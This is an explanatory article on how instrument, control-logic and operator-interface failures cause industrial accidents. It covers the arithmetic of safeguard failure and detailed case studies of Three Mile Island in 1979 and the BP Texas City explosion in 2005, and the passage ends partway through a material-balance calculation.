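# Control-system and interface failures as causes of industrial accidents

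## How industrial plants are controlled and protected

Industrial control systems are the instruments, computers, valves and screens that people use to run refineries, chemical works, power stations, dams and pipelines. Most of what matters is out of sight inside steel vessels or buried pipes, so operators and automatic controllers both act on readings. If a reading is wrong, or a screen presents it badly, competent people and working machinery can do the wrong thing. Some of the best-documented industrial accidents happened this way, from the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 to the furnace explosion at Shell's Monaca plant in Pennsylvania in 2025.

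The following sections cover accidents that an official body investigated and in which instruments, control logic or the operators' screens played a decisive part. They leave out deliberate attacks. The cases show in detail how such failures unfold, but they cannot show how often these failures cause accidents, because accidents with other causes were not selected.

### One tank, from sensor to shutdown

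A refinery tank might receive liquid from another unit and drain through a valve at the bottom. The operators want the tank about half full, because an empty tank leaves the downstream pump without liquid and an overfull one spills flammable liquid.

The chain begins with a level transmitter. (A transmitter is any instrument that turns a physical quantity into the signal that controllers and screens use.) Many level transmitters do not measure level at all. A common type measures the pressure at the bottom of the tank and infers the depth:

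depth = pressure ÷ (density × gravitational acceleration)

An engineer has to enter the density in advance. Suppose the engineer enters 800 kilograms per cubic metre, but the liquid now in the tank has a density of 700 because it is hotter or has a different composition. The instrument will read 5.0 metres when the true depth is 5.7, even though no part of it is broken. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates major hazard sites, warns of this sensitivity to density in its guidance on control systems and advises designers to measure things as directly as they can.

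The reading travels as an electric current, by convention 4 milliamps for an empty tank and 20 for a full one, so 12 means half full. Because the scale starts at 4, the control system can treat a current of zero, such as a cut wire gives, as a fault. A transmitter stuck at 12 milliamps is harder to catch, because a half-full tank gives the same signal.

Next comes the controller, which compares the reading with a chosen value, the set point, and moves the outlet valve to shrink the difference. In the simplest scheme:

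valve opening = normal opening + K × (measured level − set point)

With a set point of 50 per cent and K equal to 2, a reading of 55 per cent opens the valve ten percentage points wider than normal. The tank drains faster and the level falls back towards 50 per cent. Real controllers usually add a term that grows for as long as an error lasts, and sometimes another that depends on how fast the level is changing. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop.

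The equation uses the measured level, so the controller responds to the transmitter's reading even when it is wrong. If the transmitter sticks at 40 per cent, the controller closes the valve by twenty points and keeps it there while the tank fills, even though everything downstream of the transmitter is working as designed. The error can also spread from one loop to another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes in its 2023 guide to industrial systems that engineers sometimes nest loops, so that one loop's measurement determines another loop's set point.

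An operator monitors and controls all this through the screens, lights, alarms and buttons of the operator interface, also called the human-machine interface or HMI. If the reading passes, say, 80 per cent, an alarm sounds and the operator is supposed to act. HSE assumes that in a well-designed system an operator fails to take the correct action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, a company may be able to claim one in a hundred. These figures assume that the operator can pick out the alarm, so HSE wants each alarm to show the condition, its priority and the action required, and wants designers to prevent floods of alarms during a disturbance.

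The last safeguard in the chain is a high-level trip. A trip shuts equipment down when a stated condition occurs, whereas an interlock blocks an action, such as starting a pump against a closed valve. The trip on this tank has its own sensor near the top, its own logic and its own shut-off valve on the inlet, which it closes automatically when the level reaches 90 per cent. Designers prefer to hold such a valve open with air pressure against a spring, so that the spring closes it if the air is lost. Even so, HSE observes that the valve or other moving part is often the least reliable component of a trip.

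### DCS, SCADA and the safety instrumented system

A refinery has many loops like this one, run by a distributed control system (DCS). This is a network of computers on a single site that hold each quantity near its set point and feed the control-room displays. Supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) does a related job over long distances, for pipelines, power grids and water networks. It collects readings from field stations and sends commands back from a distant control room. NIST gives 5 and 60 seconds as examples of the interval between collections, so a pipeline operator may be looking at readings up to a minute old. Those readings also depend on a working communications link.

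The safety instrumented system consists of sensors, logic and valves used only to bring the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset limit. The tank's high-level trip is a small example. Two standards from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) cover this equipment. IEC 61508 (IEC, 2010) sets general requirements for safety systems with electrical, electronic or programmable parts in any industry. IEC 61511 (IEC, 2016) adapts them to safety instrumented systems in process plants, from specification through to maintenance.

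HSE does not count the DCS as protection, even though it already has the level reading and the computing power to do the tripping. HSE argues that companies install process control mainly for economic reasons, and that its failure is one of the ways accidents begin. It tells designers to treat the failure of an ordinary control system as the start of an accident, and accepts no claim better than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about one in eleven years. If the trip shared the control loop's transmitter, the fault that overfilled the tank would also disable the trip. After a petrol tank overflowed and exploded at an English fuel depot in 2005, the Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) therefore called for depots to have automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from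 the tank gauge.

Complete isolation between the control and safety systems, however, makes it harder to notice a faulty transmitter. If two transmitters on the same tank disagree, that is a sign that one of them is wrong. HSE recommends comparing the two readings, which requires either a connection between the systems or an operator who looks at both. NIST describes newer designs in which the safety system passes information to the control system. This connection is harmless only if a fault in the control system cannot prevent the safety system from tripping.

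### Where the chain breaks

A wrong measurement is the simplest failure and often the worst, because the controller, the screen and the alarm may all depend on the same measurement. At Texas City in 2005, for example, the level reading fell while the tower was filling.

A subtler fault is that a screen may show a valve as closed when it has only been told to close. The commanded state of a valve is what the control system told it to do, and the measured state is what a sensor on the valve shows it has done. The commanded state is cheaper to display because it needs no extra sensor or wiring. It is almost always right, but it can be wrong when the valve sticks. At Three Mile Island, a light showed that a valve had been commanded to close, but the valve was still open. A measured state can also mislead if the sensor measures the wrong thing. HSE advises plants to measure the flow of cooling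 water instead of checking whether the pump has stopped, and to measure the torque on a stirrer instead of the speed of its shaft, because the shaft keeps turning even if the blades have fallen off.

The system's logic can also be wrong. For example, someone may set the tank's trip point above the rim, or re-range a transmitter during maintenance and forget to change the alarm. Engineers call this a systematic failure, as opposed to the random failure of a worn part. A spare computer protects against a burnt-out circuit board but not against a bad program, because both computers run the same one.

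An interface can mislead operators even when all its data are correct. If the flow into a tank appears on one screen and the flow out on another, the operator has to compare the two from memory to notice that more is going in than coming out. At Shell Monaca, three nearly identical valves on one safety-system screen were confused with one another.

Safeguards also fail because people switch them off. Deliberately disabling an alarm, interlock or trip is called a bypass (or an inhibit, override or defeat). Technicians need bypasses to test a sensor without shutting down the plant, so HSE asks for each one to be authorised, recorded and reviewed.

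Finally, several safeguards can depend on the same component, such as a sensor, a power supply, or the compressed air that operates the valves. A single fault that disables more than one safeguard at once is called a common-cause failure. Human error can also cause one, as when a technician miscalibrates two instruments.

### How likely a safeguard is to fail

Engineers rate a safeguard by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when needed. A trip is idle nearly all the time, so if its sensor fails, the plant keeps running as before, and nobody knows until the tank overfills or somebody checks the trip. Periodic checks for such hidden faults are called proof tests.

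Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard approximation. Let λ be the rate of hidden dangerous failures and T the time between tests. Just after a successful test, the chance that the device has failed is zero. At a time t later it is 1 − e^(−λt), which for small values is very nearly λt. The chance therefore climbs in a straight line from zero to λT, and its average over the interval is half the final height:

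PFD ≈ λT/2

Put another way, a failure comes on average midway between two tests, so it stays hidden for half an interval.

Take λ = 0.02 a year, one hidden failure in fifty years of service. Tested every year, the device has a PFD of 0.02 × 1 ÷ 2, or 0.01. Left for ten years, it has a PFD of about 0.1. The hardware is the same and the protection is ten times worse. Even 0.1 is an average: by the end of the tenth year the chance that the device is dead has reached 18 per cent. (A bypass, while it lasts, makes the PFD 1.)

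Testing can easily lapse because most tests find nothing wrong. Lundteigen and Rausand work through an example with a slightly lower rate, two failures per million hours, and find that a device tested yearly will pass about 56 tests before it fails one. The test therefore seems like a waste of time to the person doing it, but a site with 25 such devices should find a failed one roughly every second year.

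The formula also assumes that a test finds every hidden fault. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, a guide for inspectors, lists reasons why this is sometimes untrue. A full test might destroy the component, expose workers to a hazard, or be impossible while the plant is running. The Buncefield Board gives the example of a simple level switch on a tank roof. The only way to test it fully without removing it is to raise the liquid to the level the switch is meant to prevent, which people are reluctant to do.

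Suppose the yearly test on the device above catches four-fifths of its hidden faults, and the rest remain until an overhaul every ten years. The faults caught yearly contribute 0.016 × 1 ÷ 2 = 0.008 to the device's PFD, and the rest contribute 0.004 × 10 ÷ 2 = 0.02. The total for this one device is 0.028, nearly three times the 0.01 calculated by assuming the yearly test catches every fault. A trip needs its sensor, logic and valve all to work, so their PFDs add up.

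### When layers may be multiplied

No plant relies on one safeguard if it can help it. HSL (2016), the laboratory that serves HSE, pictures the safeguards as the layers of an onion around the process. An independent protection layer is one that still works when the initiating fault has happened and the other safeguards have failed. For such layers the arithmetic is very favourable. Let the tank's control loop fail dangerously once in ten years, the operator miss the alarm one time in ten, and the trip have a PFD of 0.01:

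0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 overflows a year

That is one overflow in ten thousand years. But the chance that two safeguards both fail is the chance that the first fails times the chance that the second fails *given that the first has*. The second number equals the ordinary PFD only if the safeguards are independent. If the loop failed because its transmitter stuck, and the alarm uses the same transmitter, the alarm will certainly stay silent. The middle factor then becomes 1, and the estimate rises to one overflow in a thousand years. If the trip uses that transmitter too, the estimate rises to one in ten years, even though the tank's drawings still show a controller, an alarm and a trip.

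Partial dependence can also make the combined PFD much higher than multiplication suggests. Suppose a tank has two identical high-level sensors, either of which can trip it, each with λ = 0.02 and a yearly test. Multiplying their PFDs gives 0.0001. Lundteigen and Rausand's formula for such a pair, (λT)²/3, gives slightly more, 0.00013, because sensors tested on the same day also reach the end of their test interval together. If a tenth of all failures are common-cause failures that disable both sensors, those alone contribute 0.1 × 0.02 ÷ 2 = 0.001, about ten times the original estimate, and a third identical sensor would not remove them. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example of three transmitters with a two-out-of-three vote, common causes account for about 87 per cent of the PFD.

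There is reason to distrust the very small numbers. The Buncefield Board cites data from an American operator that put overfilling at one in every 3,300 filling operations. At two fillings a week, each tank would overflow about once every 32 years, far more often than once in ten thousand years, and a depot with thirty tanks would have about one overflow a year. The Board does not describe the protection on those tanks, so the figure cannot be used to disprove any particular calculation.

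The operator was the shared component that worried the Board most. At many depots the same person watched the tank gauge and had to respond to the last-resort alarm. An event that distracted or disabled that person would defeat both layers of protection, even if their wiring was separate. The Board thought this possibility very difficult to quantify, so it recommended a final cut-off that needs no human action.

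## Three Mile Island 1979: a light that showed the command and not the valve

In the early hours of 28 March 1979, a relief valve stuck open on the second of two reactors at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania. Cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours while the operators believed the valve was shut, and about half of the reactor's core melted. President Jimmy Carter appointed an inquiry, the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny. It found that the stuck valve alone would not have damaged the core. Emergency pumps had started automatically and were supplying plenty of water, but the operators turned them down because the instrument they trusted most showed the cooling system as nearly full.

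### The pressurizer and its relief valve

A pressurized water reactor heats water without letting it boil. Pumps push the water through the core, which heats it, and then through steam generators, where it boils water in a separate circuit to make steam for the turbine. The water in the first circuit stays liquid at around 600°F (315°C) because the pressurizer keeps it at about 2,150 pounds per square inch (psi), nearly 150 times atmospheric pressure. The pressurizer is a tall tank, open to the circuit, with water in its lower part and a cushion of steam on top. Steam compresses easily, so the cushion absorbs changes in the water's volume. A pilot-operated relief valve on top of the pressurizer opens at 2,255 psi to let steam out to a drain tank and should close again at 2,205. If it sticks open, the operators can shut the block valve, a second valve on the same line.

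In normal operation, the pressurizer is the only place in the circuit where water has a free surface, so the operators used its level to judge whether the whole circuit was full. No instrument measured the water level in the reactor vessel. The operators reasoned that if the pressurizer contained water, the reactor below it had to be full. This inference is sound as long as the water elsewhere in the circuit stays liquid.

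### The first eight minutes

Four men dealt with the start of the accident: the shift supervisor William Zewe, the foreman Fred Scheimann, and the control-room operators Edward Frederick and Craig Faust. At 36 seconds past 4 a.m. the pumps that feed the steam generators stopped, probably because water had leaked into the compressed air that works some of the valves. The steam generators then removed less heat, so the reactor water expanded and its pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut itself down. That ended the fission, but radioactive decay in the fuel kept producing heat, at first about 6 per cent of the full amount.

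Pressure now fell, and at 13 seconds the control system cut the electric power that held the relief valve open, but the valve stayed open. A single red light on the panel went out. It was labelled as lit when the valve was open, so the operators took the dark lamp to mean that the valve had closed. But the lamp showed only the electrical command sent to the valve, not the valve's measured position. Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (1980) point out in *Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* that a burnt-out bulb would have looked the same as a closed valve, and that the operators had no way to test the lamp. The plant's owner had added the light as an improvement only about a year before, after the relief valve stuck open at the same reactor.

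A second fault had already blocked the emergency feedwater. Three emergency pumps started up to feed the steam generators, and at 14 seconds an operator saw that they were running, but a valve was shut on each of the two pipes leading from them. Staff had closed both valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators never established why they were still shut that morning. The lights for these valves, unlike the relief-valve light, were correct. A yellow maintenance tag hung over one light, and nobody knows why the operator missed the other. There was no gauge for emergency feedwater flow, and Malone and colleagues think the operator could not have been expected to check two valves that are always open in normal running.

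The steam generators boiled dry in under two minutes. At about eight minutes, Faust found the closed valves and opened them. The delay did not significantly affect the outcome, but it drew the crew's attention to a real fault in the wrong part of the plant.

About two minutes in, the reactor pressure fell to 1,640 psi and two pumps began forcing in about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. This high-pressure injection is meant to replace water lost through a leak. The crew did not take it as a sign of one, because in earlier shutdowns the pressure had sometimes dipped low enough to start the injection when nothing was wrong. They watched the water level in the pressurizer, which had dipped to 158 inches near the start. By three and a half minutes it had passed the normal high limit of 260 inches and was still rising towards 400, the level of a full tank.

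The operators had been trained to avoid letting the tank fill completely with water, which they call "going solid". Without a steam cushion, a small change in water volume causes a large change in pressure, and the plant's technical specifications prohibited going solid except during a pressure test. At about four and a half minutes, Frederick shut down one of the injection pumps and cut the flow from the other to under 100 gallons a minute. He later testified that the fast-rising level had convinced him that too much water was being injected. The crew also began draining water from the reactor circuit through its let-down line.

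### Why the level rose while water was escaping

The level gauge correctly showed water rising in the pressurizer, but the operators mistakenly treated that level as a measure of the water in the reactor.

The water level in the pressurizer rose for several reasons in succession. At first the pumps added water faster than the valve let it out. Then, with the steam generators dry, the reactor water heated up again and expanded. From about five and a half minutes, boiling was the main cause. Water's boiling point falls with pressure, from nearly 650°F at 2,150 psi, well above the temperature of the circuit, to about 545°F at 1,000 psi. The open valve let the pressure drop until the water in the reactor boiled. At that pressure steam takes up about twenty times the space of the water it came from, so each gallon that boiled displaced about nineteen gallons of liquid. Because the open valve was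 at the top of the pressurizer, the displaced water flowed up into that tank, raising its level even as the reactor emptied.

The emergency procedure made the leak harder to recognise. It listed low pressure and low pressurizer level as the symptoms of a loss of coolant, which is the pattern for a broken pipe lower down. A leak from the top of the pressurizer gives low pressure with a high level, and no procedure described that combination. The crew had never seen it in the plant or on the simulator, and neither had George Kunder, the superintendent of technical support, who arrived at about 4:45.

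The panel had enough information to reveal the boiling. Malone and colleagues report that between about 20 and 60 minutes into the accident, the pressure held at 1,015 psi and the average coolant temperature at 550°F, which is almost exactly the boiling point at that pressure. But the two readings were on separate instruments, and to combine them an operator had to look them up on a curve in the written procedures, which nobody does without already suspecting that the reactor is boiling.

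### Two hours with the valve open

Other instruments did register the leak, and the crew had an explanation for each of them.

The most direct evidence of the relief valve's position was the temperature of the drain pipe below it. The pipe had no flow gauge, so heat was the only sign of flow. One procedure gave 200°F as the indication of an open valve, and another called for closing the block valve at 130°F. But a valve had been leaking slightly for weeks, so the pipe was always hot. Zewe remembered normal readings of about 198°F, with a few above 200. He recalled a reading near 230°F during the accident, which he attributed to heat left from the valve's brief opening at the start. The recorded readings went as high as 285°F. His explanation was plausible, since the valve had opened and the procedures gave no figure for how fast the pipe should cool. By tolerating the small leak, the plant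 had made its only independent check on the light unreliable.

The drain tank then filled and overflowed into the sump of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. A high-water alarm sounded at 4:11, and a safety disc on the tank burst at 4:15. The tank's instruments were on a panel outside the main operating area, so an operator had to leave the controls to read them, and they kept no chart showing trends. Frederick learned from a colleague in another building that the sump held more than six feet of water, but he did not know where it came from. He recommended stopping the sump pumps so that they would not send possibly radioactive water outside the containment.

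The crew then suspected a leak in one of the two steam generators, the B unit, which fitted most of what they saw. The water level in B was rising inexplicably, and a leak there could account for the water in the sump and the rising pressure in the building. They isolated B at about 87 minutes. The building pressure happened to drop slightly, which seemed to confirm their theory. A few minutes later someone increased the feedwater flow to the isolated B generator while the A generator boiled dry. Malone and colleagues argue that the operator used the wrong control, because the A controls on that panel were above the B controls for one pair of feedwater valves and below them for the next. They infer this from the layout, but it is hard to think of another reason for feeding a generator the crew had just isolated.

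Shortly after 5:00 the four large pumps that circulate water through the core began to shake because they were pumping steam mixed with water. The vibration gauges were seven feet up on a back panel, about twenty feet from the pump controls. The crew feared that the shaking would wreck the pumps or the pipes, so they followed their training and stopped two pumps at 5:14 and the other two at 5:41. Until then the mixture had carried off much of the heat. Once the flow stopped, steam collected at the top of the reactor and the water settled below it, leaving the upper part of the core uncovered.

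The alarms did not help the crew. More than 100 went off in the first minutes, in a room with over 750 alarm windows that nobody had grouped by importance. One shift supervisor testified that at least 52 were lit even on an ordinary day. "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel," Faust said afterwards. A computer printed each alarm in order, which should have let the crew reconstruct what had happened, but the Kemeny Commission found that the printer fell more than an hour and a half behind and at one point jammed.

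The same computer could report temperatures from sensors just above the core only up to 700°F, and it printed question marks for anything hotter. Technicians who measured the sensors' signals directly later that morning found some readings above 2,000°F, but senior staff thought these were too high to be real. Several other instruments also went off scale because their designers had chosen ranges for normal operation.

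At 6:22, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve opened, the operators shut the block valve, though Malone and colleagues put it four minutes earlier. It is unclear who thought of it. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, asked about the block valve on a conference call around that time. Frederick testified once that a supervisor from the incoming shift had suggested closing it, and another time that the crew did it because they could think of nothing else to try. Malone and colleagues write that the operators had finally compared the drain-pipe temperature, about 280°F, with the roughly 220°F at the neighbouring safety valves. They add that several of the right decisions that morning came from people who had just arrived and did not share the crew's expectations.

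The leak stopped and the pressure began to recover, but nobody restored full injection for almost another hour. In the first 100 minutes the circuit had lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its contents, through the relief valve and the let-down line, an average of 320 gallons a minute. The injection pumps had been delivering 1,000 gallons a minute when Frederick cut them back.

### The Essex evaluation of the control room

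The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, set up a Special Inquiry Group led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin. In August 1979 the group hired the Essex Corporation, a human-factors consultancy, to find out how much the control room, procedures and training had contributed to the operators' errors. Malone and colleagues carried out the study.

The study covered the first 150 minutes of the accident. The investigators used interviews and records to draw up a timeline of what each man did and where he stood. They built a full-size model of the control room from 280 photographs mounted on foam board, and had the crew walk through their actions in it to correct the timeline. They checked the panels that had mattered in the accident against design checklists from a US Army test manual. They also visited two plants from the same period, Calvert Cliffs in Maryland and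 Oconee in South Carolina, to see whether Three Mile Island was typical of its time.

On the pressurizer panel, the displays failed 48 of the 50 applicable criteria and the controls failed 35 of 43. Across the three sub-panels for the reactor coolant, the pressurizer and the steam side, displays failed 91 per cent of the applicable criteria. In the counts below, which compare Three Mile Island with the other plants, a "short operator" is a man shorter than 95 per cent of men.

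| | Three Mile Island 2 | Calvert Cliffs 1 | Oconee 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays on the rear panels that the console hides from a short operator | 503 | 0 | 2 |
| Meters mounted above a short operator's eye level | 115 | 75 | 1 |
| Different meanings of a red light | 14 | 6 | 4 |
| Components that operators had relabelled, in a sample of 100 | 43 | 65 | 34 |

The 503 hidden displays were 26 per cent of the 1,900 on those panels. Meters mounted high can be misread, because a pointer seen from below seems to be at a different place on the scale. All 75 high meters at Calvert Cliffs had a mirror behind the pointer that lets the reader correct for this, but none of the 115 at Three Mile Island did.

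Checklist scores are weak evidence of cause because they give a badly placed label the same weight as a light that hides an open valve. The civil designers of the 1960s also had no duty to follow an army manual. The comparison with two other control rooms is better evidence, since it shows that other firms were building more legible control rooms at the same date with the same knowledge, but its results are mixed. Malone and colleagues treat the 800 label changes that operators had made at Three Mile Island as a sign of poor labelling, yet the operators at Calvert Cliffs, also in their sample, had made more. Neither of the other control rooms went through this accident, so nobody knows whether a crew there would have found the valve sooner.

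The causal argument rests on several flaws: the light showed the command and not the valve's position, no gauges measured flow through the relief valve or water in the core, the drain-tank panel was out of sight, and the procedures gave no limit for drain-pipe temperature. It also depends on an assumption by Malone and colleagues that an operator checked the relief-valve light about three and a half minutes into the accident, just before the crew cut the injection. They do not cite anyone who remembered doing so.

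### "Operator error" and the replies to it

Several early investigations named operator error as the fundamental cause. If the crew had left the injection pumps alone, they reasoned, the morning would have ended as a minor incident. The Kemeny Commission agreed that this was true and denied that it explained much. It too called the operators' actions the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident. But it then asked why trained people had acted that way, and pointed to training that passed over serious accidents, to procedures that could be read as recommending the very thing the crew did, to lessons from earlier incidents that never reached them, and to the control room. Given all this, it thought, an accident like Three Mile Island was "eventually inevitable". (The sociologist Charles Perrow later made the accident a founding case of his theory of normal accidents.)

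Malone and colleagues went further and concluded that the errors were not due to any deficiency in the operators. They found no sign of fatigue or weak reasoning, and noted that Zewe had scored highest of all the plant's operators in that year's requalification examination. Their one exception was whoever had left the emergency feedwater valves shut. This seems slightly too generous, because the crew had a written instruction to close the block valve at 130°F and had tolerated hotter readings for weeks. But the whole plant had this habit, and its managers had allowed it.

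Rogovin's own report, published in January 1980, reached a similar conclusion. It attributed the operators' errors to factors largely outside their control, including poor training and procedures, misleading instruments and the design of the control room. It described the main weaknesses in reactor safety as problems of management more than of hardware.

The argument was partly about remedies. According to an NRC report in July 1979, design errors usually require a plant to shut down for rework, while human errors can usually be corrected promptly and specifically. Malone and colleagues objected that many so-called human errors come from the design, and that retraining or replacing the operator does not remove them.

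In September 1977 a relief valve of the same kind stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio, which also had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the injection, the same mistake the Three Mile Island crew later made from the same reading. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes, a seventh of the time it took at Three Mile Island, and their reactor was running at only 9 per cent power. Misreading the level therefore looks like a mistake that any crew with this training might have made. The extra two hours at Three Mile Island had more to do with local conditions, such as the light and the pipe that was always hot.

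People had drawn the lesson before 1979. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox urged the company in a memorandum to give operators clear instructions not to cut off injection in such a case. The engineer warned that at full power the Davis-Besse sequence would quite possibly have uncovered the core. An NRC official raised the danger in January 1978. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a power utility, analysed how the level could rise while pressure fell, and Babcock & Wilcox took nine months to answer. The Kemeny Commission found that none of these warnings had reached the utilities that ran the reactors. Relief valves had by then stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its customers. At Three Mile Island, an operator complained to superiors about the control room after an incident in April 1978,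 and the utility did nothing.

### What changed in control rooms

The NRC formed a team of engineers and scientists in May 1979 to work on remedies, and the team issued its first report that July, according to the NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979). Plants then had to give operators a positive indication of whether a relief valve was open, taken from a sensor on the valve or from the flow in its discharge pipe. They also had to install a meter showing how far the coolant was from boiling, so that operators didn't have to look up a curve, along with better means of detecting an uncovered core and a gauge for emergency feedwater flow. The crew in 1979 had to identify the accident before they could know which procedure applied. Utilities rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms, so an operator who sees the margin to boiling shrink now restores cooling first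 and works out the cause afterwards.

The NRC's *Task I.D* describes two broader measures for control rooms. Every plant had to review the design of its control room, much as Essex had done for Three Mile Island, and install a safety parameter display console, which shows in one place the few quantities that indicate whether the reactor is safe. The members of the Kemeny Commission had disagreed about whether to rebuild control rooms completely, but all thought that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made this accident much easier to manage.

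## Texas City 2005: a level reading that fell while the tower filled

On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a distillation tower at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, pumped flammable liquid into it for more than three hours with the outlet shut, while their screen showed the level slowly falling. The level gauge was wrong, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had drawn the wrong conclusion from an accurate one. The tower overflowed, and some of the liquid shot out of a vent stack, evaporated and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180. All the dead were contractors in or near temporary trailers, the closest of them 121 feet from the stack, and none was involved in the start-up.

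The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) spent two years investigating the accident. Its investigators held 370 interviews, tested the tower's instruments in a workshop and reviewed control-system data from five years of start-ups for the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007).

### The tower and the habit of overfilling it

The raffinate splitter was a steel tower 170 feet tall with an inside diameter of 12.5 feet. It separated raffinate, a hydrocarbon mixture used in petrol and jet fuel, into a light part that left the top as vapour and a heavy part that left the bottom as liquid. Feed entered near the middle. A pump circulated liquid from the bottom through a furnace and back, and a branch of that line carried heavy raffinate through a level control valve to storage. Under the start-up procedure, operators were to put this valve in automatic with a set point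 of 50 per cent, equivalent to about 6.5 feet of liquid in the bottom of the tower.

Operators usually filled the tower well above 50 per cent instead and worked the valve by hand, because the level swung during start-ups and, if the tower ran empty, the furnace would lose its flow and its tubes could overheat. The CSB found that in 15 of the 19 start-ups between April 2000 and March 2005, the liquid rose above the range of the level transmitter, and in eight of them it stayed there for more than an hour. A low level would trip the furnace and halt the start-up immediately, but nothing would automatically stop the feed at a high level, so overfilling had no penalty until something went badly wrong.

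The night lead operator began filling the tower at 2:15 a.m. and stopped when the transmitter read 99 per cent. He went home before five, about an hour early. The night shift's work was recorded in one line of the control-room logbook, as bringing in some raffinate "to pack raff with". The day board operator, who ran the unit from the control room after six, took this to mean that only the tower held liquid, but the night shift had also filled the pipes and heat exchangers around it.

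A second misunderstanding kept the outlet shut. The board operator believed the day lead operator had told him not to send heavy raffinate to storage because the tanks were full, but the lead operator believed he had said this about the light raffinate. The board operator opened the level control valve at 9:40 and closed it three minutes later. Feed started at 9:51, and the first two furnace burners were lit four minutes after that.

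### What the instruments could and could not show

The level transmitter covered only a five-foot band, from about four to nine feet above the tower's base. Operators could not read the level above that. An alarm driven by this transmitter went off at 3:09 a.m., when the reading passed 72 per cent, and stayed on until the explosion. Crews filled the tower past the alarm point in most start-ups, so the alarm meant little to them. The board operator remembered seeing that the night shift had already acknowledged it.

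A second high-level alarm had its own switch, wired separately from the transmitter. It should have sounded at 7.9 feet but never did. Investigators who examined the switch in the workshop found its parts worn, misaligned and jamming. The failed alarm did more harm than a missing one would have, because the board operator took its silence as confirmation that the level had come down. Neither the procedure nor the training materials gave the height at which the alarm should sound. The night shift had filled the tower well past 7.9 feet, and nobody noticed that the alarm had failed.

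The third instrument was a sight glass, a window in the side of the tower for seeing the liquid inside. Dark residue had coated the inside of the glass for years. The board operator knew this and did not ask anyone to check it. Technicians also needed the glass to calibrate the transmitter, since they had no other way to check its reading against the real level.

The flow meter on the outlet was also wrong. It kept showing about 4,100 barrels a day leaving the tower after the board operator closed the valve, when little or nothing was leaving.

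Isolation valves shut an instrument off from the tower so that technicians can work on it safely. Leaks in these valves had hindered repairs to the transmitter, the switch and the glass, which were supposed to be separate checks on one another. A wiring diagram would not have shown this common cause.

### Why a submerged transmitter reads low

The transmitter was of the displacer type. A displacer is a long weight that hangs in a chamber connected to the tower. It does not float. As liquid rises around it, buoyancy carries part of its weight, and the instrument turns the loss of weight into a level. By Archimedes' principle, the loss equals the weight of the liquid that the displacer pushes aside. It therefore depends on the liquid's density as well as its depth:

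reading = fraction of the displacer covered × (actual density ÷ calibration density) × 100 per cent

While the displacer is partly covered, the reading rises and falls with the level. Once liquid covers it completely, the submerged fraction stays at 1, and only a change in the liquid's density can change the reading. Hydrocarbons expand and become less dense when heated, so the reading falls.

The transmitter was calibrated for a specific gravity of 0.8, meaning a liquid 0.8 times as dense as water. The data sheet that should have supplied the right figure dated from 1975, when the tower did a different job with a different liquid, and it was kept in an engineer's office where technicians did not normally see it. The CSB's tests of the transmitter in three liquids showed that, when fully submerged, it would read 100 per cent at a specific gravity of 0.705. Raffinate has a specific gravity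 of about 0.67 at ambient temperature and about 0.55 at 300°F (149°C), the temperature at the base of the tower when it overflowed. All morning, the reading had therefore varied with the liquid's temperature instead of its level. Dividing 0.55 by 0.705 gives 78 per cent, the level shown on the screen shortly before the overflow.

No instrument recorded the true level, so investigators calculated it afterwards:

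| Time | Transmitter reading | Level the reading implied | Level calculated by the CSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of night filling | 99% | 8.95 feet | 13.3 feet |
| 11:16 a.m. | 93% | 8.65 feet | 67 feet |
| 11:50 a.m. | 88% | 8.4 feet | 98 feet |
| 12:42 p.m. | 80% | 8.0 feet | 140 feet |
| 1:04 p.m. | 78% | 7.9 feet | 158 feet |

The slow fall looked normal to the board operator. In his experience the level dropped when the pumps started and the tower warmed up, and he thought the liquid was spreading into equipment that had been empty.

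If the transmitter had been correctly calibrated for hot raffinate, its reading would have stayed at the top of the scale while it was submerged instead of drifting down. The board operator later said he had considered the tower safe as long as the reading was within the transmitter's range, so a reading stuck at 100 per cent might have worried him. But he still could not have told from it whether the tower held ten feet of liquid or 150.

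### The balance nobody calculated

Another way to find the level was a material balance, which subtracts what leaves the tower from what enters it. The control system had a reading for each flow, but it displayed the feed on one page and the products leaving on another, and it did not calculate the difference. The overview page left out much of the detail. The procedure did not include a material balance, and BP did not train operators to calculate one.

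The sum is short. The feed at 10:10 a.m. was 20,000 barrels a day. A barrel is 42 US gallons, so this is 840,000 gallons a day, or 35,000 gallons an hour, which is about 4,680 cubic feet an hour. A tower 12.5 feet across has a cross-section of 123 square feet. With nothing leaving, the level rises at

4,680 ÷ 123 ≈ 38 feet an hour

At that rate the feed would fill the transmitter's five-foot band in eight minutes. Subtracting the 4,100 barrels a day that the faulty flow meter showed leaving still gives a rise of 30 feet an hour, so the meter's error would not have hidden the problem.

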